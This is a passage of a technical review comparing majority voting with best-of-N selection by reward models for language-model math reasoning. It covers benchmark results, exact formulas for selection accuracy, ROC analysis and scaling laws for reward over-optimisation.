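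|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7 | 51.6 | 56.7 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.4 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 63.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.9 | 52.2 | 55.0 | 55.9 |

The vote won in seven of the nine combinations. Its largest lead, 9.1 points over ArmoRM with the Llama solver, is very unlikely to be due to the choice of test problems. Even if one rule had been right and the other wrong on half of the 500 problems, the standard error of the paired difference would be only about 3.1 points. The leads on the AIME, by contrast, are one or two problems each.

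ArmoRM is also the scorer Brown and colleagues used. It ranked high on a benchmark but still had a large loss at 128 samples, which fits the earlier concern that tests with a handful of responses reveal little about rare, high-scoring mistakes.

In the same experiments, however, two of the three reward models beat the vote even on MATH500 when the solver was Gemma. On the other four benchmarks, which consist of multiple-choice questions or grade-school problems, the vote won in only 7 of 36 combinations. The choice of benchmark can therefore determine which method looks better, even with the same three solvers and three reward models.

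### A reward model larger than the solver

The scorers in the experiments so far had at most 8 billion parameters. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger one, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, as a baseline for their method, in which a language model compares several solutions side by side. The solver was QwQ-32B, so the reward model had more than twice as many parameters as the solver.

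Toshniwal and colleagues combined 60 AIME problems with 196 from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), another competition for school students, to reduce noise. With 64 solutions to each of these 256 problems, the vote solved 175 problems (68.4%) and the reward model solved 171 (66.8%). At least one solution was correct on 218 problems, so a perfect selector would have solved 43 more than the vote and 47 more than the reward model.

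A difference of four problems is weak evidence that the vote is better. Even if those four were the only problems on which just one rule was right, and it was the vote every time, two equally good rules would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight. If there had been 20 such problems, with the vote right on 12 and the reward model on 8, the split would be quite ordinary for equally good rules.

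It is also unclear whether the 66.8% is a best-of-N result. Toshniwal and colleagues explain that reward scores can be used either to pick the highest-scored solution or to weight a vote, and that weighted voting worked better in their experiments. They don't state which method produced the figure. If it was weighted voting, best-of-N presumably scored below 66.8% and trailed the vote by more than four problems.

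The result covers only one sampling budget, so it can't show a trend across budgets. Toshniwal and colleagues nevertheless connect it to a general trend. Besides pointing to a mismatch with the reward model's training data, they write that "prior research" has shown discriminative reward models to degrade relative to majority voting at large sampling budgets. They cite no work for this statement. The reward-model studies they cite elsewhere include one by Cobbe and colleagues, which reports a declining accuracy curve but doesn't compare it with an ordinary majority vote.

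Three months later, Montgomery and colleagues still believed that nobody had systematically examined how discriminative verifiers behave as the budget grows. They too mention in their introduction that such verifiers often fall behind the vote as the pool grows. The only work they cite in that sentence is a benchmark for judging models, and they cite it for a more general point about weak performance on hard reasoning tasks. The trend seems to have been widely known among researchers before anyone had documented it well.

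*GenSelect* used a specialised mathematics reward model with 72 billion parameters as a baseline. At 64 samples, the model did no better than majority voting, whichever rule was used to choose an answer from its scores. The losses of small reward models in other studies are therefore not due only to their size.

### Process reward models and confidence scores

*Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) finds a similar problem with process reward models, a related kind of scorer. It concludes that separate process reward models bring little or no benefit with the solvers QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and may do worse than the majority vote. The problem therefore extends to solvers that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a stronger generation than the Llama solvers of 2024.

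Reward models seem to compare better with majority voting when few answers are sampled. In *SCAN* (2025), the vote among 8 samples averaged 68.7% over four tests. Four process reward models, which rated each solution by its weakest step, averaged between 68.7% and 70.1% on the same responses, so the best was only 1.4 points ahead. This fits the idea that reward models start level or slightly ahead and lose ground as more answers are sampled, but the experiment did not use enough samples to test the later decline.

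In a more recent experiment, *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) scores solutions by the solver's own confidence instead of using a trained scorer. The score is the median entropy of the next-token probabilities over the last part of the solution. Entropy is low when the solver strongly favours one continuation, so best-of-N selection picks the solution with the lowest score. The table compares this method with majority voting, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as the solver. The figures are percentages, and coverage is for 32 samples.

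| Test | One attempt | Majority vote | Lowest entropy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.5 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 87.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 45.3 | 60.8 | 49.9 | 75.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 50.0 | 65.8 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 35.0 | 56.7 |
| HMMT 2026 | 28.5 | 29.5 | 34.8 | 52.3 |

The vote beat the confidence score by 5 to 12 points on all three years of the AIME and trailed it by 4 to 5 points on HMMT. The result depended mainly on how much the vote improved on the accuracy of a single attempt, which was about 16 points on each AIME and at most one point on HMMT. The confidence score's improvement varied less. It was 11 points on AIME 2024 and between 4 and 6 points in the other tests.

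A large lead for the vote can therefore come from a problem set that suits voting, even when the scorer is no worse than usual. The way a program matches answers could also contribute to the lead. AIME answers are whole numbers, while HMMT answers can be fractions or expressions with roots, which are harder to recognise as equal. Giannone and colleagues warn that programs for comparing mathematical answers are brittle. In the *GenSelect* experiments, where a language model checked the HMMT answers, the vote among 64 solutions by QwQ-32B gained 8 points on HMMT problems from 2024 and 2025.

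On one AIME 2024 problem, the Qwen3 solver found the correct answer, 902, in one of 32 solutions, while several wrong answers occurred repeatedly. Giannone and colleagues report that the vote, the confidence scores and trained reward models all failed to choose 902. Problems like this, where every method fails, add to coverage without affecting the gap between the vote and the reward model.

### Which solvers these experiments cover

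The direct comparisons between a discriminative reward model and the vote use open models from 2024 and 2025 as solvers. These range in strength from ordinary chat models, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Of the latter, Montgomery and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and *GenSelect* uses QwQ-32B.

Other open models had passed them by a wide margin before the end of 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reached 66.6% on AIME 2025 with a vote among 32 samples per problem. *Best-of-$\infty$* (2025) reports 88.75% on the same test for a vote among only five samples from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, a model of similar total size. In *GenSelect*, the vote among 64 solutions reached 84.0% on the 256 competition problems with DeepSeek-R1-0528 as the solver and 68.4% with QwQ-32B. The paper reports the reward-model baseline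 only for QwQ-32B, the weaker solver. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger still.

The gap may not be the same size for newer, stronger solvers. A stronger solver's most common answer is right more often, but the reward model also has a larger share of correct solutions to choose from. In the study by Montgomery and colleagues, best-of-N trailed the vote at large budgets for all four solver sizes, which gives some reason to expect the gap to persist, but that series ends at a model from early 2025.

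The AIME is also becoming a poor benchmark for this comparison. With five samples from the same Qwen3 model, the vote reached 92.92% on AIME 2024, which leaves about two of the 30 problems for any other rule to gain. A reward model could still lose several problems to the vote, but it could hardly show a convincing advantage. A fair test with current solvers needs several hundred harder problems.

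## Experiments in which the reward model stays ahead

In several experiments, a reward model still beats majority voting at the largest number of samples tested, and in some its lead grows as more answers are sampled. In the best-known case, from 2023, the most successful reward model is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

### Step scores with 1,860 solutions per problem

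In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built a solver and two scorers from the base version of GPT-4. The solver wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, now known as MATH500. One scorer, a discriminative reward model like the one Cobbe and colleagues had introduced, was trained on 100 solutions per training problem, each labelled correct or incorrect by its final answer. The other, a process reward model, was trained on 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities it gave to each step being correct, which estimates the chance that every step is correct.

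With all 1,860 solutions to choose from, the process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. It beat majority voting at every budget, and its lead widened as N grew. The discriminative reward model did only slightly better than the vote. So the strongest counterexample to the trend comes from a different kind of scorer than those that lost to the vote in the experiments of Montgomery, Rakhsha and their colleagues.

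The process reward model could find correct solutions that were far too rare to win a vote. One problem asks for the simplest form of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The solver got it right in 0.1% of attempts, or about two of 1,860, and the process reward model gave the highest score to a correct solution. Lightman and colleagues picked this example by hand, but they report that the model regularly found correct solutions to problems the solver got right only a few percent of the time.

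The way the researchers collected labels may have helped the process reward model at large N. In each of ten rounds, they picked the wrong-answer solutions that the current model scored highest, asked people to label the steps, and retrained the model. When there are many samples, these high-scoring mistakes hurt best-of-N selection the most. The discriminative reward model was trained on randomly drawn solutions instead. On the easiest fifth of the problems, its accuracy fell slightly as N grew, while the process reward model's did not.

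Lightman and colleagues also tested both scorers on three Advanced Placement (AP) exams for American school students and on the AMC, the competition that leads to the AIME. These exams were too recent for the solver to have seen in training. The table gives accuracies in percent with 100 solutions per problem.

| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | Discriminative reward model | Process reward model |
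|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The process reward model scored higher than majority voting on every exam, and its overall lead of 11.6 points is unlikely to be chance. Even if the two methods had disagreed on half the problems, the standard error would be only 4.6 points. The discriminative reward model scored 3 to 11 points below majority voting on all three AP exams, so its small overall lead comes entirely from the AMC.

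### The o1 announcement

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company's o1 model solved 74% of AIME 2024 problems with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 solutions, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 solutions.

The scorer chose from 1,000 solutions, while the vote used only 64. A vote among 1,000 would probably have done little better, because the winning answer tends to settle after relatively few samples. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the scorer's lead amounts to about three of them. OpenAI gave no result for the scorer with 64 solutions, which would show whether its lead depended on having more solutions. The company also didn't explain how the scoring function works. It may have scored each solution separately, like an ordinary reward model, or it may have also used agreement between solutions.

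### A small solver on five mathematics benchmarks

The best recent evidence comes from *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which used ordinary scorers as baselines for a verifier that examines all the solutions to a problem together. The solver, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, wrote 64 solutions to each problem. The paper used 448 problems from each of four benchmarks and 134 from AMC12. Its AIME problems came from 1983 to 2024, because two years' worth would have been too few for reliable statistics.

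Three of the baselines score one solution at a time:

- The probe is a two-layer neural network that reads the solver's internal state at the last token of the answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.
- The one-layer verifier does the same job with a single transformer layer, the building block of language models, and reads all the tokens of the answer.
- The process reward model is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an existing public model with 7 billion parameters.

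Kim and colleagues trained the probe and the one-layer verifier on about 14,000 of the solver's own solutions to 224 other problems. They used the process reward model unchanged. The table shows accuracies in percent with 64 solutions per problem.

| Test | One attempt | Majority vote | Probe | One-layer verifier | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.6 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 73.9 |
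| OlympiadBench | 41.1 | 48.4 | 51.1 | 46.3 | 52.2 |
| AMC12 | 39.7 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 51.6 | 55.2 |
| AIME | 27.5 | 35.9 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 46.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 24.3 | 27.9 | 33.4 | 31.8 | 33.9 |

The probe and the process reward model beat the vote on all five benchmarks. On the AIME problems, the process reward model solved 210 and the vote solved 161, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Several of the leads grew with the number of sampled solutions. On AMC12, the process reward model led by 5.9 points with 4 solutions, 8.0 with 16 and 11.2 with 64. The probe's lead on the AIME grew from 5.2 points to 9.0 and then 13.0.

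In Kim and colleagues' full results, the vote overtook one of the three scorers on two datasets, although they write that it performed worst on every dataset. The one-layer verifier was ahead of the vote on MATH and OlympiadBench with 16 solutions but behind it with 64, even though the verifier had been trained on the same solutions as the probe. On OlympiadBench, the verifier's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 46.3% over that range, while the vote's rose from 46.8% to 48.4%.

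A length limit may have put the vote at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues stopped each solution at 4,096 tokens and then prompted the solver for a final answer. Reasoning models often need more space on competition problems, and Montgomery and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens. A solver that has to stop early may guess, and every guess counts as a full vote. A scorer that recognises unfinished reasoning can avoid these guesses without finding any mathematical errors. The earlier experiment by Montgomery and colleagues gives this explanation some support, because best-of-N fell behind the vote as they raised the limit on the solver's reasoning. The small leads on MATH also fit, since its problems are easier and probably need shorter solutions. Repeating the experiment with a higher limit would test this explanation.

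The scorers also didn't succeed with every solver. On MATH with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the probe reached only 23.9% from 64 solutions and the one-layer verifier 16.7%. Bay and Yearick measured about 27% for a single attempt by the same solver and 45% for the vote. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Bay and Yearick analysed a public dataset of solutions that other researchers had sampled at a lower temperature, which makes improbable tokens rarer. Still, the 21-point gap between the vote and the probe suggests that the vote would have beaten both scorers there.

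### Where the vote stops improving

Kim and colleagues found that sampling more solutions eventually barely improved majority voting on some benchmarks. On AMC12, voting scored 44.8% with 16 solutions and 44.0% with 64. It had reached its ceiling, which is the share of problems where the solver's most frequent answer is correct.

When a solver's most common answer to a problem is wrong, drawing more samples eventually makes majority voting less accurate. Suppose a solver gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 35% of the time with three samples, 32% with five, and about 2% with 101. As the number of samples grows from one to 101, coverage (the chance that at least one sample is correct) rises from 40% to nearly 100%.

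How many samples the vote needs depends on how close the two leading answers are. Let their probabilities be $p_1$ and $p_2$. After N samples, the leader is ahead by $N(p_1-p_2)$ votes on average, with a variance of $N[p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2]$. By the usual normal approximation, the more probable answer is ahead of its rival 95% of the time once

$$N\approx 2.7\;\frac{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

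With probabilities of 40% and 10%, about 12 samples are enough. Probabilities of 30% and 20% require about 130 samples, and 26% and 24% require about 3,400.

Close contests must be fairly uncommon on the usual benchmarks, because votes settle early. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) tested Minerva, a family of models they trained on mathematical and scientific text. Majority voting needed only 64 samples on MATH and 16 on GSM8K to reach 97% of the accuracy it had with a large sample budget. They explain that more samples only improve the estimate of which answer is most common, while coverage keeps growing because of rare answers.

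The accuracy at which majority voting levels off can differ between models. In Bay and Yearick's analysis of 10,000 GSM8K solutions per problem, it was 87% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 97% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Coverage reached 100% for both, so with the larger model a perfect scorer could have gained only three points over the vote.

Majority voting can find the correct answer even when most of the sampled solutions are wrong. In the MATH experiment where the vote reached 45%, the solver was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the solver usually got wrong. The wrong solutions to these problems ended in many different answers, so the correct answer was still the most common. To beat the vote, a reward model also has to do well on these problems, where most of the solutions it scores are wrong.

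A scorer that judges reasoning may also be unable to close the whole gap between the vote and coverage, because some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. With 256 solutions per MATH problem from Minerva's 62-billion-parameter version, the vote scored 43.4% and coverage was 84.5%. Lewkowycz and colleagues read solutions to problems where the vote failed and only one solution had the right answer, and estimated that about 30% of these solutions reached it by faulty or incomplete reasoning. After removing such cases, they estimated that coverage was still above 68%, about 25 points higher than the vote.

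### Code, proofs and questions with many right answers

Majority voting can be weak or impossible when a problem doesn't have a single short answer. Two correct programs are rarely identical, so counting matching texts is useless for code. A version of o1 that OpenAI had trained further for programming competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. OpenAI selected the programs using the published test cases, further tests written by a model and a learned scoring function, and the submissions earned 213 points. Random selection would have earned 156 on average. Selection therefore helped, but OpenAI didn't separate the effect of the scoring function from that of the tests.

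Proofs pose the same difficulty. Proofs in a formal language need neither a vote nor a reward model, because a proof-checking program can identify a valid one. A proof in ordinary prose has no final answer that could be counted in a vote, so a reward model or another judge has to choose. The reward model then stays ahead only because voting can't be used, which is no evidence that it performs well when many answers are sampled.

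Majority voting can mislead when a question has several valid answers, because the valid votes are split among them. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, studied questions about causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows show which variables influence which others. To estimate the effect of one variable on another from observed data, an analyst must hold certain other variables fixed, and often several different sets will work. In one of their illustrations, three variables form seven valid sets, while the empty set is invalid. The valid sets account for 70% of the solver's answers, or 10% each if they are equally common, and the empty set accounts for the other 30%, so the vote converges on the empty set.

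If a wrong answer is more probable than every valid answer by at least $\delta$, and the solver gives $m$ different valid answers, the theorem by Vaidya and colleagues limits the probability that the vote returns a valid one to at most

$$m\,e^{-N\delta^2/2}.$$

For the seven sets, $\delta$ is 0.2, so at N = 256 the vote succeeds at most 4% of the time. A program that recognised every valid set would succeed more than 99.9% of the time with eight samples.

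Vaidya and colleagues found the same problem in actual solutions to a benchmark of 126 questions with several valid answers. An invalid answer won the vote outright in 226 of the 576 groups of eight solutions that contained at least one valid answer. They then compared the vote with Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a discriminative reward model, and with a symbolic checker, a program that tests each solution against the rules of causal graphs. Over 1,111 groups of eight, the checker chose a valid answer 42.1% of the time. The vote was 11.3 points behind the checker, and the reward model was 11.6 points behind. The checker had an advantage because the final grading used the same rules, but that doesn't affect the comparison between the reward model and the vote, which were practically level even on questions that suit voting badly.

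As the number of samples from one of the solvers rose from 8 to 32, the checker's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 57.9%. The majority vote reached 32.5% and didn't improve between 16 and 32 samples. On related questions about the size of a causal effect, a process reward model trained to imitate the checker's scores did no better than the vote and didn't improve with more samples.

### Conditions that favour the reward model

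Much of the difference between the experiments seems to come from how accurate the vote is. Lightman and colleagues' exam results show this most directly, because the solver, the reward model and the budget stayed the same. The discriminative reward model lost to the vote where the vote scored between 72% and 82%, but beat it by 16 points where it scored 33%. In Kim and colleagues' results, the scorers had large leads on AMC12 and the AIME, where the vote scored 44% and 36%, and tiny leads on MATH, where it scored 73%. Rakhsha and colleagues' MATH500 results also fit this pattern, since the vote lost only with Gemma, the solver for which it scored lowest.

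The likely reason is that when the vote's ceiling is low, the most common answer is wrong on many problems, and those are the only problems where a scorer can improve on a vote that has settled. But there are exceptions in both directions. The process reward model of Lightman and colleagues beat the vote even on the AP exams, and o1's scorer beat it where the vote had reached 83%. On the causal questions, the vote scored only about 31%, and the reward model still didn't beat it. Even when the ceiling is low, a scorer has to recognise the rare correct solutions to improve on the vote.

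The size of the scorer explains less. Kim and colleagues' small probe beat majority voting on all five benchmarks, while the 72-billion-parameter reward model in the *GenSelect* experiment fell slightly behind it. Size may still account for the success of Kim and colleagues' process reward model, which had almost five times as many parameters as the solver.

Training on the solver's own solutions doesn't cleanly separate the scorers that stayed ahead of the vote from those that fell behind, either. The scorers of Lightman and colleagues, the probe and the one-layer verifier all had this advantage, but the one-layer verifier fell behind the vote on two benchmarks. The public process reward model, which Kim and colleagues did not train, stayed ahead on all five.

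There is better evidence that the kind of label matters. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained scorers on identical sets of solutions and changed only the labels, which came from their large process reward model instead of human annotators. Scorers trained on labels for each step picked a correct solution out of 500 more often than scorers trained only on whether the whole solution was right, for every amount of training data. The experiment didn't compare these scorers with majority voting, and step labels don't guarantee beating it. *Is PRM Necessary?* found little or no benefit from process reward models when the solvers were much stronger than the one Kim and colleagues used.

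## The first explanation: the highest score finds the scorer's errors

Best-of-N selection is right only when the highest-scored correct solution outscores the highest-scored wrong one. Drawing more solutions raises both top scores, so the result increasingly depends on rare solutions with extreme scores. If many of those are wrong, extra samples make best-of-N less accurate, even when the reward model scores most solutions sensibly. Cobbe and colleagues suggested much the same explanation for their verifier's decline.

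Rakhsha and colleagues explain that two things determine whether a correct or a wrong solution gets the highest score. The first is how many solutions of each kind there are. A solver that is right 30% of the time writes about 30 correct and 70 wrong solutions in 100 attempts, so the wrong ones have more chances at a very high score. The second is how far the scores of correct solutions lie above those of wrong ones. More sampling doesn't change the 30-to-70 ratio or the two score distributions, only which part of the distributions decides the outcome.

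### An exact formula and its limit

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for how often best-of-N succeeds on one problem. Suppose the solver is right with probability $p$ on each attempt and the N solutions are independent. Let $H(y)$ be the share of the solver's solutions, correct or wrong, that score below $y$. Assume for now that no two solutions tie.

Pick any one of the N solutions. For best-of-N to succeed by choosing it, the solution has to be correct, which has probability $p$, and the other N − 1 solutions all have to score lower. If its score is $y$, they do so with probability $H(y)^{N-1}$. Averaging over the scores $Y$ that correct solutions receive gives $p\,\mathbb E[H(Y)^{N-1}]$. Each of the N solutions has this same chance, and only one can win, so the total is

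$$P_N = N\,p\;\mathbb E\big[H(Y)^{N-1}\big].$$

The formula matches the earlier results for simple cases. It gives $p$ when the scores are unrelated to correctness, coverage when every correct solution outscores every wrong one, and $p^2+2p(1-p)q$ for N = 2, where $q$ is the chance that a correct solution outscores a wrong one.

A second way of writing the same quantity shows when accuracy falls. Let $g_c(y)$ and $g_w(y)$ be the densities of the scores of correct and wrong solutions. Among solutions that score $y$, the share of correct ones is

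$$\eta(y)=\frac{p\,g_c(y)}{p\,g_c(y)+(1-p)\,g_w(y)} .$$

Best-of-N returns the solution with the highest score, $M_N$, so its accuracy is the average of $\eta(M_N)$. Drawing more solutions pushes $M_N$ up, so accuracy can fall only if, somewhere on the scale, a higher score means a lower chance of being correct.

As N grows without limit, $M_N$ moves to the top end of the scale. Accuracy then tends to the value of $\eta$ there, which is the precision at the top of the scores. (If $\eta$ keeps fluctuating and has no limit, Iyengar notes, accuracy need not settle either.)

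As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy on a single problem tends to 100% if the solver's most common answer is correct and to 0% if it isn't, while best-of-N's accuracy tends to the precision at the top. Over a benchmark, the vote is eventually more accurate if the average precision at the top is lower than the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. With a ceiling of 73% for the vote, the reward model's precision at the top has to average more than 73% to beat it. On problems where the vote settles on the right answer, the reward model can at best match it, which fits the finding that reward models tend to do better where the vote does badly.

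### An example with three score levels

Suppose a reward model gives only low, middle or high scores. The solver is right 40% of the time on a certain problem, and its solutions divide up as follows.

| Score | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Share correct at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.004 | 0.012 | 25% |
| Middle | 0.196 | 0.048 | 80% |
| Low | 0.200 | 0.540 | 27% |

The scorer mostly works well. Half of the correct solutions score above the lowest level, compared with a tenth of the wrong ones. However, 1.6% of solutions get a high score, and three quarters of those are wrong.

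With only three levels, ties are common, and best-of-N picks at random among the solutions that share the top score. Its accuracy is the share correct at each level, weighted by the probability that this level is the highest one present. All N solutions score low with probability $0.74^N$. None scores high with probability $0.984^N$. So

$$P_N = 0.27\times 0.74^N + 0.80\times\big(0.984^N-0.74^N\big) + 0.25\times\big(1-0.984^N\big).$$

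The next table compares this with majority voting when the most common wrong answer has a 25% share and the remaining wrong solutions all end in different answers. Figures are percentages.

| N | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 49 | 40 | 64 |
| 4 | 61 | 55 | 87 |
| 8 | 69 | 70 | 98 |
| 16 | 67 | 78 | 100 |
| 32 | 58 | 86 | 100 |
| 64 | 45 | 93 | 100 |
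| 128 | 32 | 98 | 100 |

Best-of-N is ahead of majority voting at two and four samples, about level at eight, and far behind from then on. Its accuracy peaks at 10 samples, and from 81 samples onwards it is worse than a single attempt. As the number of samples grows, best-of-N's accuracy approaches 25%, while majority voting's approaches 100% because the correct answer, with a 40% share, is the most common.

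The same scores produce both the rise and the fall. A group of eight solutions probably contains a middle-level solution, which is usually correct, but has only a 12% chance of containing a high-level one. For a group of 128, that chance is 87%.

In this example, a cruder scorer would do better. If the reward model gave the middle and high levels the same score, 77% of the solutions at that combined level would be correct. Best-of-N would reach 72% accuracy with eight samples and level off at 77% with more.

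Iyengar proves the general version for a verifier that only accepts or rejects. If $s$ is the share of solutions it accepts and $a$ is the share that are both accepted and correct, picking at random among the accepted ones succeeds with probability

$$\frac{a}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^N\big).$$

This accuracy never falls as N grows, and it levels off at $a/s$, the average precision of all accepted solutions. If we take the highest-scoring solution instead, accuracy approaches the precision at the very top of the score range.

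Which of the two is larger depends on the scorer. Iyengar compared them on 492 real software issues, with a coding agent making 22 attempts at each and a language model scoring the patches. With budgets of 2 to 16 attempts, taking the highest score beat every fixed cut-off tested. At those budgets, at least, the finer distinctions near the top of that scorer's range helped.

### Why accuracy at ranking pairs does not settle the matter

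Developers often summarise a scorer by how well it ranks pairs. Kim and colleagues report this as AUROC, the probability that a random correct solution scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The three-level scorer has an AUROC of 70%. AUROC determines best-of-N accuracy at two samples, as the formula for N = 2 shows, but barely constrains it at larger N.

Two made-up scorers show how open it is. With the first, the scores of correct solutions follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of wrong solutions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the second, correct solutions have mean 1.275 and standard deviation 1, and wrong ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The difference between a correct and a wrong score is then also normal, so the share of pairs ranked correctly is

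$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1}}\right)\approx 0.76 \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.275}{\sqrt{1+2.25}}\right)\approx 0.76 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A test on pairs can't tell the two scorers apart. The table gives their best-of-N accuracies, in percent, for a solver that is right 40% of the time.

| N | Equal spread | Wrong scores more spread out |
|---|---|---|
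| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 52 | 52 |
| 10 | 75 | 62 |
| 100 | 90 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 28 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 |

The ratio of the two densities explains the difference. With equal spread, $g_c(y)/g_w(y)=e^{\,y-1/2}$, which grows without limit, so a solution with a high enough score is almost certainly correct. With the second scorer, the ratio rises at first and then falls towards zero, because wrong solutions have the wider score distribution and so the higher density at very high scores. A solution that scores 2.3 is correct 66% of the time, one that scores 3.8 about half the time, and one that scores 5 only 20% of the time.

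Accuracy in the second column falls slowly. At 100 samples, best-of-N is still more accurate than a single attempt, although its accuracy approaches zero as the number of samples grows. Knowing the limit is therefore little help in predicting accuracy for the numbers of samples people actually use, unless we also know how fast accuracy approaches it.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that the shape of the scorer's ROC curve determines how accurate best-of-N is on each problem. This curve plots the share of correct solutions above a cut-off score against the share of wrong solutions above it, for every possible cut-off. The area under it is the AUROC. In the limit of many samples, only the curve's slope at the end where the cut-off is highest matters. If that slope is $k$, the formula for $\eta$ gives a limiting accuracy of $pk/(pk+1-p)$. The AUROC barely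 depends on that small part of the curve.

Dorner and colleagues also conclude that results at small budgets generally can't predict results at large ones, so testing a reward model with 16 samples generally won't show how well it will work with 1,000. Rejection sampling, which keeps drawing solutions until one scores above a cut-off, doesn't avoid the problem. They find that it beats best-of-N for the same compute, but that both methods converge to the same accuracy as compute grows.

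Published AUROC figures are also less informative if they pool solutions from many problems. A scorer can raise its pooled AUROC by giving high scores to solutions to easy problems, which doesn't help it choose between solutions to the same problem. On the software issues, Iyengar measured an AUROC of 0.79 with all solutions pooled but only 0.75 within issues.

### Reward over-optimisation

The same pattern was known earlier in the training of general assistants, where researchers call it reward over-optimisation. It means selecting so hard for a score that the quality the score is meant to measure goes down. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" and used its preference labels to train smaller ones,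 with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected responses by a smaller model's score and scored the selected responses with the gold model.

They express the strength of selection as a distance $d$ between the selected responses and the solver's ordinary ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For best-of-N,

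$$d=\sqrt{\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}},\qquad R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $R$ is the average improvement in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each reward model. Quality rises at first, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted a run with 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they lost less to over-optimisation.

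Quality declines gently because $d$ grows slowly with N, from 1.8 at 64 samples to 2.4 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 60,000. According to the formula, a curve that peaks at 64 samples returns to its starting quality only at about 890,000. These curves measure average quality for open-ended responses, where no vote is possible, so they don't carry over directly to accuracy on maths problems. They still show that quality under best-of-N can rise and then fall in a setting where the loss is easy to measure.

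Four years later, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examined how the peak depends on training data. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak quality grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data helped less than the one before. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

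The accompanying theory gives a reason to expect a limit. A given number of comparisons contains limited information about which responses are good. Once the number of samples reaches the same order as the number of comparisons, further sampling can't raise the best achievable gain.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out when best-of-N is provably worse than other ways of using the same scores. Take true quality and scores that both lie between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the scores over the solver's own responses. They bound how far best-of-N falls short of an ideal choice by roughly

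$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N .$$

The coefficient $C$ is large when the solver rarely writes good responses. The first term shrinks with more samples because the solver is more likely to have written a good one. The second term grows, and Huang and colleagues construct problems on which best-of-N loses that much, apart from logarithmic factors.

The square root comes from rare responses. Best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it was under the solver. A response that the solver writes once in N attempts contributes only 1/N of its squared error to the average, so its score can be off by as much as $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. A reward model with $\varepsilon=0.01$ looks nearly perfect on average, but it could still overrate one response in 100 by 0.1, or one in 2,500 by 0.5.

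No selection method can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than $\varepsilon\sqrt C$. Even with the best N, best-of-N can in general guarantee only a shortfall of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, which is much larger when $\varepsilon$ is small. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, for instance, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is ten times as large as $\varepsilon$.

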